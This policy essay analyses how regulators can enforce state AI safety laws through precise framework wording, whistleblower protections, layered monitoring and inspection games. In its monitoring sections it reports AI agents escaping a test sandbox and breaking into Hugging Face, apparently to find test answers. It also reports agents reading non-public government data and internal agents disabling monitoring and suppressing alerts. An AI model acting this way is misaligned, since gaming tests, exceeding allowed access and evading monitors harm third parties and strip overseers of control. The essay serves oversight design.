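The easiest remedy is for a regulator to write to Developer A before its next release and ask which of several scores counts, how many refusals are too many and what ends a hold. The answers would carry some legal weight because the state laws ban materially false statements. If Developer A answered that the highest score counts and then relied on the average, its answer could be evidence of a violation.

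Regulators can also publish guidance for all developers. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. The agency could also explain how it interprets common phrases. For example, it could say that it will read "before release" as "before the first customer has access" unless a developer's framework defines it differently. Such guidance creates no new duty, but it would make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that a phrase was unclear.

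Requiring minimum content would go further. The Illinois act asks a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each required subject, so a vague paragraph might comply. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the European Code, with headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and for how well safeguards work. Headings help an auditor find the promises but don't make them precise. ARI would require more detail. For every type of risk, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and why that is sufficient, what model behaviour or test result triggers a response, and when it notifies the government. New York's new office might be able to demand some of this by rule, but California and Illinois would probably need new legislation.

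Dean Ball, whose view Gallagher discusses, shares the American Enterprise Institute's worry that prescriptive rules would soon be out of date. This is a serious objection to a law that sets the limit at 20%, but a much weaker one to a law that makes each developer name a test and choose a limit, since the government would not have to pick either. Gallagher prefers to copy American accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

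### Promising less when promises bind

Precise wording puts a company at greater legal risk. If a competitor of the invented Developer A promises only to "consider biological risk as appropriate", and each company releases a model that scores 22%, Developer A has broken the law but its competitor probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would tell Developer A to copy the competitor's wording.

Gallagher believes that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the document describes how it assesses and mitigates risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Both descriptions can be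 accurate, because a company can explain its approach without committing to specific steps. The episode is consistent with Gallagher's view but does not prove Anthropic's motive.

Firm limits can distort developers' measurements as well as their promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, wrote that its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, he does not believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Since the policy was voluntary, such pressure doesn't come only from the law. Developer A's staff would feel it whenever a score of 21% blocked a release.

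Defenders of SB 53 compare it with the voluntary practices that came before it. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it argued that SB 53 would formalize what many developers already did and make developers publicly accountable for their commitments. A modest promise that a state can enforce may well be worth more than a detailed one that a company can drop without penalty, but only if the modest promise commits the company to something it could fail to do.

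A company also can't escape all liability by moving its promises into a voluntary policy, because the bans on false statements about catastrophic risk also cover statements made outside the framework. Older laws may apply too. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

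Gallagher considers SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation too small to deter the largest developers. If so, it also gives them little reason to weaken their frameworks. Higher fines would increase both their incentive to comply and their incentive to write weaker frameworks.

A legal minimum addresses the problem more directly, because no developer can promise less and all competitors face the same minimum. ARI proposes that the regulator review its standards periodically and never let them fall below the level already set. Some developers may welcome this. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. However, one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors.

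Developers would still have little legal incentive to promise more than the minimum. ARI's answer is that when one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator can require it of all developers in the next review. That could discourage a company from demonstrating one, but its competitors would then have to bear the same cost.

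## Spreading the monitoring among people who see different parts

Someone has to notice when a developer breaks a promise, however precisely it is worded. No single party could have checked all six of Developer A's claims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty after a model's release, when partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of apps built on the model may each see one warning sign.

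The table shows what each party typically sees, though a contract or a law can widen or narrow the view.

| Who | What they see | Why they would report | Where they can report | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Decisions, test results, shortcuts taken under deadline | Conscience; fear of sharing the blame | Managers, an internal channel, a state attorney general, the EU AI Office | Other teams' work |
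| Internal auditors | Approval records and internal controls across departments | It is their job | Senior management and the board | Anything outside the scope that management sets |
| Outside evaluators | A model's behaviour during days or weeks of testing | Reputation, though hope of another contract pulls the other way | The developer; the public, if the contract allows | Later versions and internal use |
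| Computing suppliers | How many chips ran, and when | A legal or contractual duty, if there is one | The developer; authorities that ask | What the chips were computing |
| Business customers | How the model behaves in their own products | Losses and their own liability | The developer, regulators, the courts | Unreleased models |
| Users | Single conversations and visible failures | Anger or injury | Complaint forms, public incident databases, the press | The cause, and whether others had the same problem |
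| Independent researchers | Patterns over many trials of a released model | Publication | Papers and bug reports | Unreleased models and internal records |
| Victims of incidents | Traces on their own systems | To stop the damage and recover losses | Police, the developer, a public statement | Who did it and why |
| Watchdog groups | Everything the developer has published, including old versions | Their mission; publicity | The press, a state attorney general | Everything unpublished |
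| Other regulators | Filings in their own field, such as securities or data protection | Their own mandate | The AI regulator, if secrecy rules permit | Matters outside that field |

The people who are best placed to see whether a developer is meeting its safety duties often have the most to lose by reporting a failure. Employees can lose their jobs, and outside evaluators can lose a client. Victims have good reason to report harm but know little about what caused it.

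### Who uncovered corporate frauds

Research on accounting fraud gives some idea of which of these people come forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, and industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each. The companies' auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, exposed 7%. Together, the auditors and the commission, whose job includes looking for false accounts, exposed no more than employees did.

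The economists attribute this pattern to incentives and access to information. Employees come across fraud in their daily work, but reporting it hurts their careers. Among those whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Money seems to offset some of that risk. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. SB 53 offers employees no such reward.

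The study covers only discovered frauds, so it doesn't show who would have found the others. Employees could account for a larger share of discoveries in AI because, as the comparison with payroll showed, few outsiders would notice a skipped safety test.

### A fault found on the road

In the Volkswagen case, people with no inside information found the problem by measuring the product. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the team's laboratory tests.

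The researchers could show that something was wrong but not why. They published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen did not admit to the software until September 2015. In between, the company blamed technical faults and recalled cars. California's air-quality regulator retested the cars and found that the recall had not solved the problem. Officials got an explanation after they threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models.

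An independent researcher could check a released AI model in much the same way, by comparing its behaviour in ordinary use with the developer's published test results. Unlike a Volkswagen, however, a model that a developer uses only in-house isn't available to outsiders, so regulators depend mainly on the developer's staff for information about it.

### Which employees the law protects

In California, protection depends on what the employee reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may tell the authorities about what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. This covers a broken promise from the developer's framework, a missing incident report or a misleading public statement.

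SB 53 is stricter about reports of dangers that break no law. It protects only reports from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and must stem from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a risk of 49 deaths would not count.

Suppose a data-centre engineer at the invented Developer A learns that the company skipped the biological test in its framework. The law protects her if she tells the state's attorney general. Now suppose the company ran the test, the model scored 19% against the limit of 20%, and the company released it, but she still considers it dangerous. She has no violation to report, and a court might have to decide whether someone who maintains servers is a covered employee. SB 53 doesn't protect an outside tester hired for a month in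 either case.

Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform the board every quarter. LawAI points out that an employee may use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. If she reports an honest suspicion on thin evidence and the company works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim.

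The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. LawAI thinks she could win damages, but an article in Tech Policy Press criticises the statute's remedies as ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation over them.

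*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the law more broadly. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them. US laws on aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits in comments to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers feared for their trade secrets.

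The law protects some people who report problems before harm occurs, though Winshell suggests it protects almost nobody. Employees can report a broken framework before it has hurt anyone, and covered employees can report a catastrophic risk that has not yet caused harm. But he is right that the law leaves out contractors. Developers often hire them for safety testing, so they may be the first to see that a test was badly done. Concern for trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude them, because a law could protect reports to the attorney general without protecting leaks to the press.

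Illinois will go somewhat further than California from 1 January 2027. Its rules for covered employees are similar, but also let them report to the state's emergency management agency or call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. SB 315 also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect employees who disclose a violation of the act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover a report to a journalist. New York relies on an existing law that also protects contractors and covers reports of dangers that violate no law.

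The European Union has the broadest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also has an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but if her employment contract falls under California law, she probably cannot rely on the directive if her employer fires her for reporting. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities, but that promise would be harder for her to enforce than the directive.

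### The victim noticed first

The first warning of the Hugging Face break-in came from Hugging Face itself. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers.

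| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weeks before the attack | According to California's complaint, OpenAI misses or ignores signs that agents have escaped and are misusing other companies' resources |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and shuts it down |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
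| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The dates of the attack and of its discovery by OpenAI come from OpenAI's own technical report. Hugging Face could see more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems but not where they came from. OpenAI had the records that could explain those actions, but didn't connect the two until about a week after the attack. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. An attack on a company with weaker security might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

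KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the escape, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes safety evaluations. However, the statute excludes only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. A state lawyer could therefore argue that the escape was reportable, but would also have to show that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

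The second case involves Australian government websites, including a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | OpenAI's models access non-public data |
| September | The Australian government receives a report of the access |
| October | OpenAI tells the press that it has been reviewing its models' past activity and has notified affected organisations |
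| 16 November | California cites the June access in its complaint |

At least two months passed between the access and the report, while Hugging Face announced its break-in within days. One possible reason is that an agent reading data through a web portal can look much like an ordinary visitor. The victim may then never notice, and has to rely on the developer to search its own records and report what it finds.

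The break-in was one of many incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had no such failures, not looked for them, or not disclosed them.

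### What a watchdog can find in published documents

Watchdog groups, by contrast, have plenty of published documents to work with but no access to the company. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI denies the claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, supports parts of both accounts. It states that OpenAI had "recently realized" that its wording could suggest any internal use of such a model required the safeguards. It also acknowledges that the company's monitoring of internal use would not have met that requirement, because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. If the critics' reading of the framework is right, OpenAI came close to conceding the breach in its own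 report.

OpenAI interpreted the wording to mean that there was a breach only if GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. It told Nolan that substitute tests and its internal experts had found no such ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

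The claim therefore remains unproven. To settle it, a regulator would need the framework that was in force on 5 February and any internal documents showing how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release. If the staff treated the safeguards as mandatory, the later explanation would look like an excuse. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan.

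In September the Midas Project made another claim, which would be easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), the tiers were missing for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it complied with the law and that its older framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

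The Midas Project can show that the tiers are missing from the published reports, but not whether OpenAI assigned them internally. A regulator could find out by asking for each model's tier and the date it was assigned.

Both claims depended on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. A developer that published less would have given the group less to check, so a lack of complaints about a secretive company is no evidence that it complies.

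### Why separate evidence matters more than numbers

Suppose Developer A skips its biological test, and four parties might notice and report it. For illustration, assume an employee has a 30% chance of doing so, an outside evaluator 20%, a business customer 20% and a watchdog group 10%. If they rely on separate evidence, so that one party's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 40%. The chance that at least one does is about 60%, twice the employee's chance alone.

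Now suppose that all four depend on one log kept by Developer A, and that the log omits the event half the time. They still catch the event 60% of the time when the log includes it, but never when the log omits it, so their overall chance of catching it falls to about 30%.

Adding more readers of the same log helps very little. A fifth reader with a 30% chance would raise the total to only 36%, and even a thousand readers could not raise it above 50%. But someone with the same 30% chance and separate evidence, such as an evaluator's own notes, would raise it to 51%. A regulator with money for one more monitor should therefore first ask where that monitor's information would come from.

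A real log may also be more likely to omit the events that matter. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. If an agent can disable the monitoring that would record its misconduct, it is too optimistic to assume that the log misses events at random.

Signals from different people can also justify an inquiry together when none of them would alone. For example, Developer A tested its model in early April 2027 and then trained it for another week before releasing it. The outside evaluator knows the fingerprint of the version it tested. A customer notices that the released model plans laboratory work better than the published results suggest. The cloud provider's records show a large job running in the second week of April. Each observation has an innocent explanation, but together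 they give a regulator good reason to ask which version Developer A released.

### False alarms and unwatched gaps

More monitors also produce more false alarms. OpenAI tested a system that looks for dangerous cyber content in its model's answers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. The company warns that so many false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers.

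The problem gets worse when breaches are rare. Suppose Developer A's systems record 10,000 unusual events in a month, of which 10 are breaches. A monitor that flags 90% of the breaches and 5% of everything else will raise about 509 alarms, and only 9 will be for breaches. If a second monitor with the same error rates looks at separate evidence, about 8 breaches and 25 harmless events will trigger both monitors. An investigator who starts with those 33 cases will find a breach in about one of every four. She should still sample the rest, because about two of the ten breaches are not among the 33.

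Triage means sorting reports by urgency before investigating them fully. It helps to ask early on what each person saw firsthand. Ten complaints that repeat one newspaper article count as one source, but a matching entry in a supplier's records would add a second. The regulator should also consider how severe the problem is and whether evidence could be lost. If Developer A deletes its test logs after 30 days, the regulator should tell it to keep them before deciding whether the complaint is credible.

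Regulators shouldn't let automatic alerts displace reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. An employee who sees an AI agent nearly escape may therefore have nowhere obvious to report it.

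Other gaps arise because each group assumes that another is watching. Developer A's evaluators might assume that the company monitors its internal use, while its managers assume that the evaluators would have reported any serious problem. Public agencies can make the same mistake. LawAI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. A warning about such a danger could reach both offices without either having to act.

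Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the attorney general's office is hiring an AI expert, which should help it recognise a serious report. The two offices could also agree in writing which of them responds to each type of warning, and send a harmless test report through every channel to check that it reaches someone who can act on it.

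## Deciding whom to inspect, how often and how deeply

A regulator with many warnings and few inspectors can't follow up on everything. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, from aircraft safety to the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They concluded that a public body auditing advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, though they call their estimates rough. A new state office will probably start with far fewer, so it has to choose which developers to visit, when to go and how long to stay.

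### Five kinds of inspection

Routine inspections take place at fixed intervals. US law, for example, requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller, healthy banks. With a fixed schedule, all firms know what to expect, and inspectors can compare this year's findings with last year's. But a firm that knows the date can prepare for the visit and become less careful afterwards. Yearly visits also suit AI poorly, because a model could be on the market for eleven months before anyone looks at its test records.

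Random inspections select firms by lottery, so no firm can count on avoiding inspection, and the results give a fair picture of all firms, including those that attract no suspicion. The second advantage is smaller in frontier AI because there are few developers to draw from. A lottery is more useful there for choosing dates, releases and records within each company.

Risk-based inspection concentrates on the firms or activities where a breach would do the most harm or bring the most profit. American food law, for example, requires the government to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least every three years and others at least every five. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into areas in which cheaters gain more, and cheaters concentrate on the same areas. But an AI regulator would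 calculate a developer's risk score largely from what the developer tells it. A company that understates its model's abilities would get a lower score and fewer visits, so the regulator has to choose some visits without using the score.

Event-triggered inspections follow a warning from an employee, a customer or another monitor, or a planned event such as a release. Inspectors waste less time because they already have a reason to look. However, they will miss problems that nobody noticed, and they will rarely inspect a secretive company that generates few complaints.

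Any of these inspections can be unannounced. Surprise matters most when inspectors are checking something the company can change quickly. For example, if they want to know whether software at Developer A, an invented company, blocks unsigned releases, a week's notice gives engineers time to fix a block that wasn't working. Surprise adds little when a cloud provider holds the records. A practical drawback is that the one engineer who understands the test logs may be on holiday.

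Nuclear inspectors combine several kinds of inspection. Avenhaus models a year that ends with a thorough inspection, which is certain to find any violation, and includes shorter interim inspections, which might miss a violation but could reveal it sooner. If the penalty exceeds what a state could gain from a whole year of cheating, interim inspections are pointless in this model, because the state complies anyway and they only produce false alarms. Interim inspections are easier to justify for AI developers, because no year-end inspection could be certain to find every violation and a dangerous AI model can do harm within weeks of release.

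### What to sample and what to read in full

Inspectors also have to decide how many records to examine. If they draw n records at random from a large set, their chance of finding at least one faulty record is about

1 − (1 − share faulty)ⁿ

Suppose Developer A logged 9,000 instances of staff obtaining access to model weights last year, and 1% of them lacked the required approval. Each randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being for approved access, so the chance that all 299 records in a sample are is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. A sample of 299 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved instance. Checking it at 20 minutes a record would take about 100 hours. The same sample size would work for 90,000 records if 1% lacked approval.

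A clean sample doesn't prove that every record is sound. If only 0.1% of records lacked approval, a sample of 299 would include one about 26% of the time. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every faulty record they see. If they recognise only half, they need about 600 records for the same 95% chance of detection. They also have to draw the sample from a complete list, because it can't include an access that the company never logged.

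Random sampling is a bad way to find a single record that matters more than the rest. Suppose the file on one of Developer A's releases contains 400 records, and one, the entry showing which checkpoint the testers used, is false. A random sample of 40 records has only a 10% chance (40 ÷ 400) of including that entry. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to read 380 records.

Inspectors should therefore check every decisive record and sample only the routine ones. A record is decisive if an error in it could change the conclusion. For Developer A, the decisive records are those that show whether the six claims in its biological-testing promise are true, such as the fingerprint of the tested version and the time the first customer got access. With four releases a year, inspectors would have 24 claims to check, which is manageable.

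Routine records need closer inspection when a small error in them could change what the developer was required to do. The test has 200 questions, so one wrongly graded answer changes the score by half a percentage point. If the model got 20 right, its score is 10%, far enough below the 20% limit that inspectors need to check only a sample of the grades. If it got 40 right, inspectors should check every grade, because the score is exactly at the limit and one more correct answer would have required Developer A to hold the release.

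### The inspection game

The sampling formula treats faults as accidents, but a company that breaks a rule deliberately will consider how likely an inspection is. Tsebelis (1989) illustrates the difference in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* by noting that carrying umbrellas doesn't make rain less likely, whereas police have less reason to patrol when drivers obey the speed limit. He applies the same reasoning to regulated industries and their inspectors.

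Game theorists have studied such situations since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to conceal a violation (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). The version here follows Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, with the names and numbers changed.

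Developer A gains g = $30 million by skipping a safety test and releasing early. If the regulator catches the breach, the developer loses F = $100 million. An inspection costs the regulator c = $1 million, and the regulator values a catch at B = $20 million. For now, we assume that an inspection always finds a breach. The table gives each side's result in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
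|---|---|---|
| Developer A complies | Developer 0; regulator −1 | Developer 0; regulator 0 |
| Developer A breaches | Developer 30 − 100 = −70; regulator 20 − 1 = 19 | Developer 30; regulator 0 |

If the regulator always inspects, Developer A complies and the inspections waste money. If the regulator therefore stops inspecting, Developer A breaches, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

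The inspection rate, p, depends on Developer A's choice. A breach brings in g and, with probability p, costs F, so it is worth g − pF on average, compared with zero for complying. Developer A is indifferent when g = pF, so p = g/F = 30/100, or 30%. Developer A would always breach at a lower rate and never at a higher one.

The regulator's payoffs determine the breach rate q. An inspection costs c and has probability q of catching a breach, which is worth B to the regulator. The regulator is therefore indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when c = qB, which gives q = c/B = 1/20, or 5%.

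Doubling the penalty to $200 million cuts the inspection rate to 30/200, or 15%, but the breach rate stays at 5%, because F does not appear in c/B. Bigger penalties make developers more cautious at first, the regulator responds by inspecting less, and developers then return to their old breach rate. Tsebelis concludes that a regulator who wants fewer breaches has to change the inspectors' incentives. In this example, halving the cost of an inspection would halve the breach rate to 2.5%.

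This result depends on B staying the same when F rises. In Munich the transport company keeps the fines, so doubling the fine doubles what each catch is worth to the company and halves fare dodging. An AI regulator might also value a catch more if it led to a larger penalty.

The evidence for Tsebelis's conclusion is mixed. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters, but this doesn't show that punishment has no effect. Laboratory experiments partly support him. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that inspectors in these experiments inspect less when penalties rise, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. Higher fines therefore probably prevent some breaches, but if inspectors cut back, the number is probably smaller than a legislator might expect.

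### Publishing the odds

The 5% breach rate persists because the regulator would rather not inspect when everyone complies, and developers know it. If the regulator made a credible public commitment to inspect 31% of releases whatever happens, a breach would cost Developer A $31 million on average and bring in $30 million, so it would comply.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces this idea to the mathematician Michael Maschler and proves it for a general two-player game, under certain conditions on the payoffs. One condition is, in effect, that breaches must hurt the regulator enough. If the average breach does $50 million of harm to the public, a 5% breach rate costs $2.5 million per release. Inspecting 31% of releases costs $310,000 per release, only slightly more than the $300,000 the regulator was already spending at 30%. With these numbers, the commitment is worthwhile if a breach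 does more than about $6 million of harm.

The commitment has to be believable. The paper suggests a "roulette wheel" or similar device that selects inspections with a verifiable probability. A regulator could publish the odds, let an outside official witness the draw, and report afterwards how many inspections it carried out. It would also need protected funding, because inspections that deter every breach will find none, and an agency whose budget depends on the number of breaches it catches would look useless when its programme was working.

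Regulators should publish the odds of an inspection but keep the dates secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that knows which reports an auditor will check. The company misreported only in the others and was never caught, but when the dates were random and secret, the auditor caught it every time. The simulated companies follow fixed rules and have no profits to protect, so the result doesn't predict how real developers behave. Avenhaus found that ticket inspectors in Munich made checks at about the rate the theory recommends, but brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check.

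### When an inspection can miss the breach

The assumption that inspections always detect breaches fits AI worst. A ticket inspector can see at once whether a passenger has a ticket, but an AI inspector might read every file on a release and still miss that the model behaved differently during its tests than it does in use, or that someone edited a log.

If an inspection finds a breach with probability d, the regulator has to inspect at a rate of g/(dF) to deter Developer A. If d is 50%, the required rate rises from 30% to 60%. If d is 30%, the regulator has to inspect every release. Below that, Developer A expects to gain from a breach even if every release is inspected. Avenhaus derives an equivalent limit for arms control, where deterrence fails if the chance of missing a violation is too high.

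Inspecting fewer releases more deeply can deter breaches better, but only if the extra time raises the detection rate enough. Suppose a regulator expects ten releases and can pay for ten inspector-weeks, and a breach earns the developer $30 million but costs it $100 million if caught. If inspectors spend one week on each release and find a breach 25% of the time, a breach costs $25 million on average, so it still pays. If they instead spend two weeks on each of five randomly chosen releases and find a breach 70% of the time, the chance of being caught is 50% × 70% = 35%. A breach then costs $35 million on average and no longer pays. If the second week raised the detection rate only to 40%, the chance of being caught would drop to 20%, and one-week inspections would be better.

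*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for data protection. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls, and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching any given fault in a yearly audit and about 69% over three years. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting matter more than additional auditors. In its formula, though, checking 10 controls instead of 8 helps exactly as much as recognising every faulty control instead of 80% of them. The conclusion depends on automated checks being almost free, which may be true for access permissions but not for a biological test that needs specialists. The three-year figure is also of little use if a developer releases a dangerous model in the first year.

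The game also assumes that the regulator knows how much a developer gains from a breach. Releasing a month early might be worth far more than $30 million to an AI developer, and outsiders can only guess the amount. If the gain exceeds the loss from being caught, no inspection rate is high enough to deter the breach. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a hundredth of the F used here, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed release.

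Recent theoretical models of AI oversight often leave out these difficulties. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) analyses audits of whether companies have removed personal data from their AI models, and assumes the auditor has complete information about a key characteristic of the AI model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes a properly designed audit with sufficiently large fines. A regulator can use such work to see what would follow if audits worked, but not to predict how often real inspections will find anything.

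*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) presents a model in which everyone misreports if the auditor's budget falls below a certain threshold. For example, with Developer A's numbers, a regulator that can afford two perfect inspections for ten similar releases, and spreads them evenly, inspects 20% and deters nobody. If it publicly commits to choosing at random from only the six riskiest releases, each of those has a 33% chance of inspection, which is enough to deter a breach. The regulator must then rely entirely on other monitors for the remaining four.

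Real developers and regulators also meet repeatedly. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), a published exchange with Tsebelis and Peter Ordeshook, William Bianco objected that Tsebelis's model should cover repeated encounters. A regulator that catches Developer A in March can inspect it more closely for the rest of the year, which makes a breach less attractive without raising the fine. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* acknowledges that most inspected parties obey the law in practice. The 5% breach rate results from the chosen numbers and is not an estimate of how many real developers cheat. The game also doesn't cover a team that forgets a test. No penalty would have deterred that mistake, but an inspector could still discover it.

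### A year's plan for three developers

The following plan is for 2028, in a state that gives its regulator the power to enter premises and demand records. The regulator has 100 inspector-weeks, roughly what two or three people can do in a year. All three companies are invented:

- Developer A releases four models a year and has a precise safety framework. In April 2027 it released a model that had a week more training than the version it had tested.
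- Developer B releases one model a year, but its staff use unreleased models for months beforehand. Its framework is vague, and it publishes little.
- Developer C trains models above the computing threshold but earned only $420 million last year, so it doesn't need a framework. It releases two models a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The released model may differ from the tested one | Outsiders can't see how it uses models internally | It may cross the revenue threshold; its public statements may be false |
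| At every release | Check all decisive records: 4 × 3 = 12 weeks | The same: 1 × 3 = 3 weeks | Check the published facts: 2 × 1 = 2 weeks |
| Announced yearly inspection | Sample 299 access records; try to release a dummy model without approval: 12 weeks | Examine internal use and the controls on it: 16 weeks | Check revenue and training compute: 3 weeks |
| Unannounced visits of 4 inspector-weeks | 1-in-6 chance each month: 8 weeks on average | 1-in-6 chance each month: 8 weeks on average | 1-in-24 chance each month: 2 weeks on average |
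| Expected total | 32 weeks | 27 weeks | 7 weeks |

That leaves 34 weeks in reserve for unscheduled visits. The regulator should decide in advance what will trigger one, such as an incident report, a credible complaint about a decisive record, or a released model whose fingerprint doesn't match the tested one. The regulator orders the company to preserve its logs on the day of the trigger, and inspectors arrive within a week.

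Developer B releases the fewest models but gets the longest yearly inspection, because other monitors see so little of it. Before that visit, the regulator should ask Developer B in writing what the vague phrases in its framework mean. Developer C gets little attention for now. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2028, it will need a framework from 1 January 2029, and the regulator will have to divide its time differently.

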